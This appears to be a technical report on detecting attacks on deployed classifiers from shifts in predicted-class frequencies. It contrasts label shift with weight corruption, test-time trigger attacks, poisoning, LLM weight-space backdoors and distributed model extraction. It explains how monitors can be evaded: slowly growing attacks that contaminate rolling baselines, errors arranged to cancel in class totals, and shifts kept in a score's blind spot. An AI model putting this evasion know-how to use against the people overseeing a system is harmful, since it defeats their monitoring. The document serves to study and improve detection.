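The divergence from the normal frequencies is 0.0017 in both cases. About 2,300 payments are enough to detect a change of this size 80% of the time. But no number of payments would show which of the two had happened, even though the bank misses eleven times as much fraud in one case as in the other.

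### Estimating label shift

Lipton and colleagues show how to recover the true frequencies from the predicted ones by assuming that the confusion matrix has not changed. They start from the case where each class keeps producing the same kinds of input, so that only the class frequencies move. A fixed classifier then gives each class the same mix of predictions as before. The owner can measure M on labelled data, observe q on unlabelled traffic and solve for π:

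π = M⁻¹q

For two classes this becomes

fraud share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

With the bank's figures, the formula gives (1.88% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.99%. This is correct if fraud has really fallen, but the result is the same if an attack has halved the catch rate. In that case, the bank concludes that fraud has halved when it is actually missing more fraud than before.

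The method also requires that every class in the current traffic appear in the labelled data and that M be invertible, which means the classifier has to respond differently to different classes. A weak classifier magnifies noise in the estimate. With a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flagged share becomes an error of 0.11 points in the estimated fraud share. With rates of 10% and 5%, the same error becomes 2 points.

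Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that reads chest X-rays. It predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients for several months, then in 5% in January. Since the model is fixed, they reason that the patients must have changed. An owner worried about attacks can't assume this, because corrupted weights and poisoned adaptation change the model, and altered inputs change what members of a class look like. In each case, the old confusion matrix no longer applies.

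Under the method's assumptions, the predicted class frequencies change if and only if the true frequencies do, so predicted classes are a good detector of label shift. When Lipton and colleagues removed half the fives from the reference data in a handwritten-digit test, comparing the classifier's outputs detected the difference more often than a leading method that compared the images themselves. This sensitivity is a nuisance for an owner looking for attacks, because ordinary changes in class frequencies can also trigger the detector.

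The estimated fraud share can fall outside the possible range of 0% to 100%. With the bank's original rates, any possible fraud share leads to a flagged share between 1% and 90%, so if the classifier flags only 0.5% of payments, the formula gives a fraud share of −0.56%. When Lipton and colleagues use the estimates to retrain a classifier, they set negative values to zero, since sampling error can produce them for rare classes. A monitor should instead report values too far below zero to be noise, because label shift alone can't explain them. An attack that keeps the flagged share between 1% and 90% will not produce an impossible estimate.

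### How much real traffic varies

Small ordinary changes are enough to match the divergence that Nguyen and Nguyen report. If every class share rises or falls by the same fraction r, each difference q − p is ±rp, and the chi-squared approximation gives

D ≈ ½ Σ (rp)²/p = r²/2

A divergence of 0.006 corresponds to r of about 11%. For example, five of ten classes might each go from 10% of traffic to 11.1%, and the other five from 10% to 8.9%.

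Fraud rates often move by more than that. In the applications for online bank accounts described in *Turning the Tables* (2022), the monthly share of fraud ranged from 0.85% to 1.5% over eight months. *Temporal Knowledge Distillation for Time-Sensitive Financial Services Applications* (2023) gives monthly counts for about 588,000 online card payments, and the fraud rate calculated from them was 2.5% in the first month and 4.0% in the second. The bank's classifier in the example above would have flagged 3.3% of payments in the first month and 4.5% in the second. The divergence between the two months is 0.0024, more than the 0.0017 that results from halving the catch rate.

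The swing is much larger in Bitcoin transactions. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) studies a public set of 46,564 labelled transactions in 49 time steps. Illicit transactions made up 11.6% of the training period but only 0.3% of some later steps. In those steps, even a classifier that made no mistakes would show a divergence of 0.11.

Maganti calls this a textbook case of label shift because the overall distribution of transaction features stayed about the same distance from the training data throughout. But Maganti also describes a fall in recall, the share of illicit transactions that a classifier catches, and label shift alone can't lower a fixed classifier's recall. Some of the fall may be chance, since one of the steps had only three illicit transactions, but the remaining crime may also have looked different. Ordinary change can therefore alter the confusion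 matrix too, so a confirmed drop in accuracy doesn't prove an attack.

These fraud figures are true class frequencies, whereas *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured a deployed model's own predictions. It counted alerts from a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases through the week of those cases, the program flagged between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients a day, and the divergence between the two most different weeks was only 0.0007. Three weeks after the first cases, it flagged 21%. The divergence between that week and the one three weeks before the first cases was 0.057, about 80 times as large.

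Nobody had attacked the program, but hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the alert count alone would have understated the rise in alerts per patient. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and we can't tell from the alert figures whether the program was also making more mistakes. The University of Michigan paused the alerts without knowing this, after nurses reported too many.

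An owner could set the alarm threshold from the variation seen in past weeks instead of from the noise floor. If the hospitals had done this after nine quiet weeks, their threshold would have been tight, and ordinary change would have set off a false alarm in the tenth or eleventh week. A history long enough to include such changes would give a much looser threshold, and most attacks could then go undetected.

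### Slow contamination of a rolling baseline

Rolling baselines are attractive when legitimate traffic changes a lot, because the alarms stop once the new traffic fills the window. An attack that grows slowly can exploit this, since its traffic also becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose an attacker redirects traffic to one of ten equally common classes, adding half a percentage point each week until 5% of all traffic is redirected in the tenth week. The owner compares each week with the one before. Each weekly step produces a divergence of about 0.0001, against 0.0100 for the full 5%. With 10,000 predictions a week, the threshold for comparing two weeks at the 5% significance level is 0.0017, so no single step stands out. Comparing each week with a frozen baseline of the same size would probably reveal the attack in the fourth week, when 2% of the traffic is redirected.

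Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured the effect in a related setting, where groups of accounts jointly query a chatbot to train a copy of it. Khilar added simulated 50-account campaigns to real ChatGPT conversations and tried to detect them from the topics of the queries. The monitor compared each week with the previous four weeks and set its threshold from the previous eight.

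The monitor caught 95% of campaigns that began abruptly. When a campaign grew steadily through the eight calibration weeks, the monitor caught it only 12% of the time after it reached full volume, because the growing campaign had contaminated both the baseline for normal traffic and the scores used to set the monitor's threshold. On later weeks that Khilar had not used to design the detectors, gradual growth cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32% and that of two others to 2% or less.

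Freezing the reference at the early weeks raised detection of the gradual campaign from 12% to 44%, but it gave false alarms in 5.2% of clean weeks, against a target of 1%. In a separate test, thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later clean weeks. Freezing the baseline therefore recovered less than half of the lost detection and reintroduced the problem of a baseline that goes out of date.

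Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies beside the rolling ones and to check whether the thresholds drift. Keeping both is sensible because a steadily widening gap between them at least gives the owner something to investigate. But the gap is not a reliable detector by itself, as a test that Khilar used to track it caught only 3% of the gradual campaigns.

The percentages don't apply directly to class frequencies, because Khilar's monitor looked for accounts whose queries moved together, and the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. But any monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic has the same weakness.

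### Breaking the tie with labels

To tell an attack from label shift, an owner needs separate information about M or π. The most direct way to get it is to label a small sample of predictions, and which predictions the owner labels matters more than how many.

In the bank example, checking only the payments that the classifier flags, as fraud teams usually do, would be almost useless for telling the attack from a real fall in fraud. Of the 1,880 flagged payments, 900 (47.9%) are fraudulent after the attack, compared with 890 (47.3%) after a real fall in fraud. Telling these two rates apart would take nearly 70,000 labels.

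After the attack, 1.12% of the payments that the classifier lets through are fraudulent, compared with only 0.10% after a real fall in fraud. In a random sample of 500 unflagged payments, the bank would expect between five and six frauds in the first case and usually none or one in the second. If it treats three or more as a sign that the catch rate has dropped, it will detect a drop about 92% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1.5% of the time. The bank would have to contact the 500 customers because it can't wait months for complaints.

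An audit of this size is practical after an occasional alarm but not after a daily one. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that monitors without labels react to harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and that each false alarm wastes labels. Their system combines an unlabelled warning signal with limited labelling, and in their experiments it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average. For a bank with 100,000 payments a day, even 1% would mean 1,000 labels daily, so the audit has to label a far smaller share.

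Checking the inputs can take less work. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the label-shift assumption by reweighting the old labelled inputs to the estimated class frequencies and comparing the result with current inputs. If fraud has really halved, today's payments should resemble the old ones with about half the fraud removed. If an attack has corrupted the model's weights, today's payments should resemble the old ones without reweighting. The two cases differ in only about 1% of payments here, so the comparison needs a lot of traffic and features that separate fraud well from legitimate payments.

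Knowing about events outside the classifier also helps in interpreting alerts. The hospitals knew that the pandemic had arrived and that they had cancelled operations, so a change in patients was the more likely explanation for the extra alerts. Such knowledge makes label shift plausible but doesn't rule out an attack at the same time.

If the audit shows that the catch rate has fallen, the bank still has to find out why. If the model doesn't adapt, the bank can rerun it on old labelled payments or compare it with a second model. A worse result on the old payments means the model itself has changed. If the result is the same as before, it's more likely that fraud now looks different, either because criminals are deliberately evading the classifier or because their methods have changed for other reasons.

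## What published attacks did to class frequencies

Studies of attacks on classifiers usually report how often the attack succeeded and how much accuracy the model lost. Few report how the predicted-class frequencies changed, although an owner without labels may have little other evidence of an attack. The most direct published measurement comes from Nguyen and Nguyen, who attacked models that use test-time adaptation and compared the predicted classes with those of the same models adapting without an attack.

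### A trigger attack on adapting models

Nguyen and Nguyen used CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C, a similar set of degraded images with 100 classes. The simulated service processed inputs in batches of 200, and the attacker supplied half of each batch. About 9% of the other users' inputs, or roughly 5% of the whole batch, carried a trigger. The attack succeeded on a triggered input if the model assigned it the class the attacker wanted.

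The experiments used two triggers and five adaptation methods, including Tent. In this table, ordinary inputs came from other users and contained no trigger. Accuracy with adaptation is an average over the ten combinations of trigger and method.

| Test set | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, no attack | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, under attack | Accuracy without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
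| CIFAR-10-C | 79–96% | 73.8% | 43.7% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67–93% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 88–97% | 49.6% | 27.1% | 37.5% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence between the attacked and unattacked models' class frequencies was about 0.006. FCA, an earlier class-wide attack that Nguyen and Nguyen ran for comparison, produced a divergence of more than 0.03 and a visible spike in one class. It also succeeded less often, on 50% to 63% of triggered inputs.

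The attack succeeded somewhat less often when it stayed close to the normal class frequencies. A variant that ignored them succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, but its divergence was much higher and its predictions were concentrated in a few classes.

The attack also needs a large share of the traffic. With Tent and one of the triggers, the success rate on CIFAR-10-C was 90% when the attacker supplied half of the batch, 34% at three-tenths and 15% at one-fifth. At one-fifth, accuracy on ordinary inputs was no lower than without an attack. An owner who never checked class frequencies might still notice one customer sending half of all inputs, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts.

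### Accuracy fell much further than the frequencies moved

The accuracy columns show that the attack's harm extended well beyond the triggered inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy for ordinary users fell by 30 percentage points. FCA lowered accuracy less, to 51.2%, even though its divergence was larger. On ImageNet-C, accuracy for ordinary users would have been higher if the model had not adapted.

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence D of 0.006 means that the total variation between the two sets of class frequencies is at most √(D/2), or 0.055. Changing 5.5% of the predictions would therefore be enough to turn one set into the other. But a 30-point fall in accuracy means that at least 30% of the predictions on ordinary inputs changed. If both figures cover the same inputs, most of the changes cancelled out in the class totals, as happens when a classifier starts labelling some pictures of cats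 as dogs and other pictures as cats.

Whether this attack counts as stealthy depends on the definition. Wu and colleagues, in their earlier study of adapting models, called a targeted attack stealthy if it preserved accuracy on the other benign inputs. The attack in the table fails that test badly. Nguyen and Nguyen judge stealth by the class frequencies, and add that a fall in accuracy could be mistaken for the effect of a batch of unusually difficult inputs.

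Their definition fits an owner who has no labels, but a few labels would be enough to expose this attack. Suppose the owner labels 30 inputs from ordinary users and raises an alarm if the model got 17 or fewer right. With the average accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, this check would detect the attack about 95% of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time. The check assumes the owner knows what accuracy to expect, and fog or a bad camera would change the expected accuracy.

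### Whether an owner could detect 0.006

Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that their attack is harder to detect than class-wide attacks. This comparison is right because the number of predictions needed to detect an attack is inversely proportional to the divergence, and their attack's divergence is at least five times smaller. But they did not run a detector on the class frequencies or give a false-alarm rate, so they haven't shown that an owner would miss the attack.

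The table gives estimates based on the methods used above for the toy example, assuming ten equally common classes, a stable class mix, an exactly known baseline and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Predictions in the window | Noise floor | Detection rate, divergence 0.006 | Detection rate, divergence 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one batch) | 0.0225 | 14% | 66% |
| 1,000 (five batches) | 0.0045 | 66% | over 99% |
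| 2,000 (ten batches) | 0.00225 | 95% | over 99% |

In a single batch, a divergence of 0.006 is far below the noise floor, and even the class-wide attack would go undetected about a third of the time. If the owner pools batches, a window of about 1,300 predictions, fewer than seven batches, would reveal a divergence of 0.006 with 80% probability. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same detection would take about 1,800 predictions, which a busy service could collect in minutes.

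These estimates are optimistic in two ways. Predictions in the same batch are not independent, because the model normalises them with the same mean and standard deviation. An odd batch can therefore shift many predictions in the same direction, and the real noise may be higher than the formula gives. The estimates also assume a stable class mix, but modest ordinary changes in the mix can produce the same divergence, as shown earlier.

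Nguyen and Nguyen compare the attacked model with one adapted without an attack. A more basic difficulty is that an owner usually has no good substitute for this baseline.

An owner who had the unattacked predictions for the same inputs would not need KL divergence, because they could compare the two sets input by input and see that at least 30% of the predictions for ordinary users had changed. Without those predictions, the owner could not calculate the figure of 0.006.

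Nguyen and Nguyen also measured entropy drift and disagreement between altered copies of the same input. They acknowledge that they have not tested some kinds of monitors, such as detectors of drift over time.

### How many predictions lie behind the figure

Nguyen and Nguyen do not state how many predictions they used to calculate the divergence, but the accuracy figures give a rough lower limit. If 30% of predictions change at random among ten equally common classes, with no overall drift towards any of them, the two sets of frequencies will still differ by chance. For a paired comparison of n inputs, the average divergence is about 10 × 0.3/n, or 3/n. With the roughly 91 ordinary inputs in one batch, this is 0.033, well above the reported 0.006. It falls to 0.006 at n = 500, so they probably pooled at least several hundred predictions.

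Pooling reduces noise, but it can also hide real shifts. CIFAR-10-C contains 15 kinds of degradation, including fog and snow, at five levels of severity. If an attack makes a model predict too many cats in fog and too few in snow, the two errors partly cancel when the predictions are pooled. The divergence of the pooled frequencies is at most the average of the separate divergences, weighted by the number of predictions, and can be much smaller. An owner whose cameras are all in fog would have no snow errors to offset the fog errors, so the shift they see could be larger than the pooled one.

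With Tent and one of the triggers, the attack's success rate ranged from 76% on pictures with altered brightness to 97% on pictures with altered contrast. If the class frequencies also varied between these conditions, a pooled value of 0.006 would make the attack look stealthier than it was in the worst condition.

### Which predictions the figure counts

A monitor counts every prediction, because it can't distinguish inputs that carry a trigger or come from an attacker from the rest. Nguyen and Nguyen define stealth more narrowly, as keeping class frequencies normal on inputs that come from other users and that the attacker isn't trying to misdirect. They don't say whether the 0.006 covers only those inputs.

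The choice can have an effect larger than the whole reported figure. In a batch of 200 with nine triggered inputs and a 90% success rate, the attack sends about eight inputs to the target class. The table shows the divergence these inputs would produce if the ten classes were equally common and every other prediction stayed the same.

| Predictions counted | Share redirected by the trigger | Divergence |
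|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only (91) | 0% | 0 |
| All inputs from other users (100) | 8.1% | 0.025 |
| The whole batch (200) | 4.05% | 0.0067 |

If the reported change in class frequencies excludes the triggered inputs, a monitor that counted all other users' inputs would probably measure a change several times as large. If the reported change covers the whole batch, the triggered inputs would account for roughly all of it, and the many wrong answers on ordinary inputs would have almost no net effect on the frequencies.

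The whole batch also includes the attacker's own inputs, which make up half of it. If the attack moved only one in ten of them to a single class, it would redirect 5% of the traffic and produce a divergence of 0.010. An attack could therefore look stealthy on other users' inputs while the owner's monitor showed a clear shift.

The experimenters chose the share of triggered inputs. If only one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, redirecting those inputs would barely change the class frequencies, and any signal would have to come from damage to predictions on the other inputs.

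### Weights corrupted until accuracy falls to chance

Attacks that destroy a model's accuracy should be much easier to detect. But the studies that demonstrate them rarely measure how often the model predicts each class, and those frequencies can't be inferred from accuracy.

Abumandour and colleagues counted an attack as successful once accuracy fell to chance, meaning the share of the most common class. This threshold was 11.2% on their ten-class image sample, 25% on a multiple-choice test for language models and 50% on a two-class task. A model that always predicted the most common class would have a divergence of ln(1/t), where t is that class's usual share, which gives 2.2, 1.4 and 0.7 nats for the three tasks. A model that guessed at random in the usual proportions would have a similar accuracy but a divergence of zero.

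Abumandour and colleagues report no counts of predicted classes, so their results don't show which of these happened. They did test a label-free monitor that compares the model with a second, smaller one. It flagged 9% of inputs in normal operation and over 96% after the attacker had corrupted both models.

Other researchers describe the outputs without giving frequencies. Rakin, He and colleagues write in *T-BFA* that earlier untargeted attacks on weights could send all inputs to one random class. Özdenizci and Legenstein instead describe the attacked models as random output generators.

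*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* comes closest to measuring the concentration. The researchers flipped single bits in the compiled program that runs a network, rather than in the stored weights, and recorded which class came to dominate the output after each harmful flip. In a network trained on pictures from ten classes, one class dominated after 39% of the 8,091 harmful flips and another after fewer than 1%. In another network of the same type, trained on pictures of clothing, one class dominated after 89% of harmful flips.

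These percentages are shares of bits, not of predictions. They show that some classes are much more likely than others to dominate a damaged network's predictions, and that the favoured class depends on the training data, but they don't show what share of predictions that class receives.

In one example, a single flip cut accuracy from 87.2% to 11.0%. If the test pictures were evenly divided among the ten classes, a model that always predicted the same class would score 10%, so this model must have predicted other classes for at least 1% of the pictures. It could have predicted one class for 99% of them, giving a divergence of 2.2, or its predictions could have been almost random, giving a divergence near zero. The published results omit the ten class counts, which would show how the predictions were distributed.

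### A divergence limit for language models

One can judge a small divergence by comparing it with the difference between two unattacked models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, provides such a comparison for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Tanveer averages the KL divergence between the original and modified models' probabilities over all positions in a prompt. The modified model passes if this average stays below 0.01 on each of eight fixed prompts.

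To put the limit in context, Tanveer trained two copies of GPT-2, an older language model, on the same text with the same settings. Only the random seed, which determines chance events during training, was different. The copies differed by 0.0566 on average, and by 0.030 to 0.103 on individual prompts. They would not pass as a match on any of the eight prompts, although nobody had tampered with either.

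The 0.01 limit is a strict definition of stealth, because a model that passes is closer to the original on these prompts than the two innocent copies are to each other. If the limit were used as an alarm threshold for newly trained versions, it could give a false alarm after every harmless retraining. Tanveer notes that the GPT-2 comparison is not a calibrated noise floor, partly because the limit is applied to other models too, and that passing is not a statistical test of equivalence. Results on eight prompts are also weak evidence of how a model behaves on other text.

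These numbers can't be compared directly with the 0.006 for class frequencies. Next-token divergence compares two models' full probabilities at each position and then averages the results, while class-frequency divergence adds up each model's predictions and then compares the totals. If one model labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and the other labeled them all correctly, comparing their predictions on each picture would show a large difference. With equally many cats and dogs, though, their class frequencies would be identical.

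The method of comparing an attack with ordinary variation also applies to an adapting classifier. Researchers could run the unattacked service several times with the same inputs in a different order and calculate the divergence between runs. An attack with a divergence of 0.006 would be well hidden if those runs typically differed by 0.01, but would stand out if they typically differed by 0.0005.

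### What a stealth claim should report

A divergence is evidence of stealth only if readers can work out what the classifier's owner would have seen. To do that, they need to know how many predictions the divergence was computed from, how many classes there were, and whether the predictions came from one set of conditions or several. For example, detecting a divergence of 0.006 would take 1,300 predictions with ten classes but over 3,000 with 100.

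Researchers should also state which baseline they used and whether an owner could obtain it. A paired comparison with unattacked adaptation helps measure what the attack did. A second comparison, with earlier clean traffic, would show what a typical owner could detect. For both comparisons, the main figure should include every prediction the service made, with separate figures for ordinary, triggered and attacker-supplied inputs.

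Benign variation should be measured in repeated runs without an attack, under the changes the service would normally meet. For the image tests above, these could include a different order of inputs, a moderate change in the class mix and a switch from one kind of degradation to another. The spread of divergences across these runs gives a threshold that, unlike the theoretical noise floor, allows for correlated predictions.

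The most important result is the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, for several window lengths. Low detection in one batch of 200 is weak evidence of stealth, because the same test would often miss the class-wide attack too. Researchers can check this by running a conspicuous attack through the same detector. If the detector misses that attack too, the test had too little data to support any claim.

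Estimating a detector's false-alarm rate precisely takes many clean windows. CIFAR-10-C has 75 combinations of degradation and severity. If a detector raised no false alarms in 75 independent clean windows, one for each combination, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such windows without a false alarm.

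## What class frequencies cannot show

Collecting more predictions makes smaller changes in class frequencies detectable. But some attacks leave the frequencies unchanged, and frequency monitoring can't detect them however many predictions it uses.

### Frequencies and changed answers

Suppose an owner runs an attacked model and a clean copy on the same n inputs, and the two disagree on a share d of them. Each disagreement takes a prediction out of one class and puts it in another, so it changes two class shares by 1/n each. It can add at most 2/n to Σ |q − p|. Total variation is half of that sum, so

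total variation ≤ d

If the total variation between the two models is 0.20, at least 20% of the answers have changed. Some of the changes could be corrections, but at most one model is right on any input where they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%. If the clean copy is wrong on 8% of inputs, the attacked model is wrong on at least 12%.

KL divergence doesn't show how many answers changed. Suppose a class that normally gets one prediction in a million now gets 1% of predictions. The divergence is 0.082, about eight times the value for the 5% redirection in the toy example, yet the attack may have changed only 1% of the answers. Total variation is a better measure for an owner who wants to know how many answers changed.

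### Errors that cancel

A KL divergence of zero does not limit how many predictions are wrong. Suppose a perfect classifier has ten equally common classes, and an attack makes it label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Then 20% of its predictions are wrong, but each class still gets 10% of the predictions, so the divergence is zero. If the attack instead made it label each class as the next one, and the last as the first, every prediction would be wrong and the divergence would still be zero.

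An attack can leave class frequencies unchanged even when the classes it confuses aren't equally common. If cats are 12% of traffic and dogs 8%, labeling every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat gives a divergence of 0.016, which a window of about 500 predictions would probably reveal. But an attack that labeled all the dogs as cats and only two-thirds of the cats as dogs would move 8% of the traffic each way, making 16% of the answers wrong with no divergence.

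The same thing can happen with two very unequal classes. The bank's classifier in the earlier example flags 2,780 of 100,000 payments, of which 1,800 are fraudulent. An attack could make it clear all 1,800 fraudulent payments and flag 1,800 more genuine ones instead. The total would stay at 2,780, but the bank would catch no fraud. A fraud team investigating the flagged payments would soon notice, because normally 65% of them are fraudulent and now none would be.

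Exact cancellation probably takes deliberate effort, but partial cancellation can also hide many errors. With ten equally common classes, an attack that made the classifier label 80% of cats as dogs and 70% of dogs as cats would make 15% of its answers wrong. The divergence would be only 0.001, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 7,800 predictions.

Researchers who only want totals make use of the fact that class counts can be accurate even when individual predictions are wrong. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) cites a 2008 result by Forman, who showed that one can estimate how common a class is even when the classifier does poorly on individual records. The method uses the classifier's known error rates to correct the count, but it does not correct the individual predictions.

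### Rare inputs and missed harmful content

The divergence falls with the square of the redirected share, so halving the share roughly quadruples the number of predictions needed to detect the attack. By the time it is detected, the attacker has changed about twice as many answers. The figures below assume ten equally common classes.

| Share redirected | Predictions for 80% power | Answers changed by then |
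|---|---|---|
| 5% | 780 | 35 |
| 1% | 18,000 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 1.7 million | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 174 million | 16,000 |

A patient attacker gets more wrong answers through before an alarm is likely, and an attacker who needs only a few dozen wrong answers can finish long before that point.

Class frequencies are also a poor way to monitor safety classifiers, which block harmful messages to or from a chatbot, because they change much more when an attack fails than when it succeeds. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 1% of messages, and attackers add 500 harmful messages to every 100,000. If the classifier blocks them all, the blocked share rises to 1.49%, which takes about 3,700 messages to detect with 80% power. If it passes them all, the blocked share falls only to 0.995%, because the total grows while the number of blocked messages stays the same. Detecting that change would take about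 31 million messages.

The blocked share would fall noticeably if people whose messages the classifier used to block learned to disguise them, but it would also fall if people sent fewer harmful messages. Monitors of safety classifiers can use scores as well as class frequencies, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does.

### When frequencies show more than accuracy

Overall accuracy can also miss attacks, some of which class frequencies can reveal. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at intersections in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as cars made the network classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test data as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

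As Dahme points out, ruining one class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. Trucks are 2.7% of the recordings, so losing 95.7% of them costs at most 2.6 percentage points. The accuracy didn't fall at all, which suggests that either the clean network already recognised few trucks or gains on other classes offset the loss. The test was also small, since the 94.87% rate that Dahme reports for a variant of the attack matches 37 trucks out of 39.

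Dahme doesn't report how often the network predicted each class, so the figures here come from an idealised calculation. If the clean network predicts every class at its true share and the attack's only effect is to make it classify trucks as cars, "car" rises from 84.4% of predictions to 87.0%, "truck" falls from 2.7% to 0.1%, and the divergence is about 0.023. The divergence would be similar, 0.026, if cars were 40% of predictions and trucks 3% before the attack, and 96% of the trucks were then classified as cars.

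The share of cars matters so little because, when all of a small class's predictions move to a much larger class, the divergence roughly equals the small class's share rather than scaling with its square. If the same number of predictions had moved to "car" from all the other classes in proportion to their sizes, the divergence would have been only 0.0027.

The owner could detect this attack by counting truck predictions, without computing a divergence. In 200 predictions, the clean network would predict "truck" about five times, and the attacked network usually wouldn't predict it at all. An alarm set to go off at one truck prediction or fewer would detect the attack about 98% of the time and go off on the clean network about 3% of the time. Detecting a 2.6-point fall in accuracy would take roughly 1,000 labelled recordings.

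A baseline is hard to find. The attack took place during training, so the deployed network was never clean, and a baseline from its first month would contain hardly any trucks. The owner would need predictions from an earlier network or a separate count of trucks, such as one from a toll gate. Even then, a quiet week for freight could look the same as an attack.

Dahme also tried to build a trigger by stamping a small patch on the images of sound used as input to the network. The network misclassified trucks equally often with and without the patch. The 48 relabelled recordings were about a quarter of all the truck recordings in the training data, which left too few correct examples to learn from. The attack was meant to affect only chosen inputs, but it affected the whole class, which made it easier to see in the class frequencies.

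### What a small divergence guarantees

A small divergence limits what an owner can learn from predicted classes. For any rule that uses n predicted classes to decide whether to raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm on clean traffic, and the miss rate is one minus the probability of an alarm under attack. The two rates add up to one minus the amount by which an attack raises the probability of an alarm, and that increase can't exceed the total variation distance between clean and attacked windows.

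Pinsker's inequality, which *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) uses to argue that a poisoned model can pass for a clean one, says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). For n independent predictions, the divergence of the whole window is n times the divergence D of a single prediction. Hence

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

A rule that raised alarms at random would have rates that add up to exactly one. The table applies the bound to the divergence of 0.006 that Nguyen and Nguyen report. The last three columns give detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. Two of them are approximations, and the last assumes ten equally common classes.

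| Predictions | Error rates add up to at least | Ceiling from the bound | Best test if the owner knew the exact shift | Comparison of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.755 | 29% | 12% | 6% |
| 200 | 0.225 | 82% | 46% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 97% | 66% |

With 20 predictions, no analysis of the classes can reliably detect the attack. With 200, the bound allows a fairly good detector, though even the best possible one would find the attack less than half the time. Beyond 333, the bound no longer limits how well a detector can do. An attack with a fixed divergence per prediction can stay hidden only for a limited time, unless that divergence is zero.

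Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, has long used the same reasoning. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treats the eavesdropper's task as a statistical test between ordinary messages and messages with hidden content. He measures security by the KL divergence between their distributions, where zero means perfect security. Distributional stealth resembles this measure, but it compares only class frequencies, which are one summary of what a classifier's owner could see, while Cachin's divergence covers the entire message, which is everything the eavesdropper sees.

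*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes a second common definition, under which a system is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of message apart. The distinction also matters to owners, because a large divergence in the full data means that a good test exists, but they still have to find it and be able to run it.

### Tests that use more than the classes

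The guarantee fails for tests that see more than predicted classes. According to the data-processing inequality, summarising data can lower the KL divergence between two distributions but never raise it. If the full record of a prediction includes the input, the scores and the predicted class, its divergence splits into two parts:

D(full record) = D(classes) + Σ q · D(record within each class)

Neither part can be negative. A small first part leaves the second free to be as large as it likes.

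Suppose an attack leaves every class share unchanged but makes the model less confident. In each class, the clean model gives 80% of its predictions a score above 0.9, and the attacked model gives 60% a score that high. The divergence between the two models' class distributions is zero, so class frequencies would not reveal the attack, however many predictions were collected. But the divergence for the share of high scores is 0.105, and about 40 predictions would be enough to detect the change with 80% power.

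Like class frequencies, scores summarize the data and can miss some shifts. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) studies monitors that score how well each new example fits with earlier ones and watch for a change in the pattern of scores. It constructs a very large shift in the data that leaves that pattern unchanged. The score in that example depends only on how one variable relates to another, so the monitor misses any shift that changes both variables but preserves their relationship.

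*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) finds that every fixed score of this kind has such a blind spot. It splits a shift into a visible and a hidden part whose divergences add up, much as in the formula above, and warns that an attacker who knows the score can keep a shift entirely in the hidden part. *Conformal Blindness* suggests using several scores at once. This should help, because the attacker must then satisfy several constraints with the same inputs, but some shift may still satisfy them all.

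### Why accuracy can't be estimated without assumptions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an owner cannot, in general, work out a model's accuracy from a record of every input and output. The proof assumes that the owner also knows the full distribution of inputs and correct answers before deployment, and the exact distribution of inputs now. Even then, the owner can determine an arbitrary classifier's current accuracy only if these facts, together with some assumption about what has changed, leave just one possible relationship between inputs and correct answers.

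Suppose the bank's payments can be told apart only as suspicious-looking or ordinary-looking, and the classifier flags the suspicious-looking ones. Normally 2,780 of every 100,000 payments look suspicious, but today 5,000 do. Here are three possible explanations for the increase.

- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs has changed, but each kind of payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before.
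- Under label shift, fraud has become more common, but fraudulent and genuine payments look the way they always did.
- Criminals have learned to make all their payments look ordinary. There are 2,000 frauds as usual, and for some unrelated reason more genuine payments look suspicious.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Disguised fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
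| Fraud caught | 3,237 | 4,045 | 0 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 1,763 | 955 | 5,000 |
| Fraud missed | 195 | 449 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,958 | 1,404 | 7,000 |

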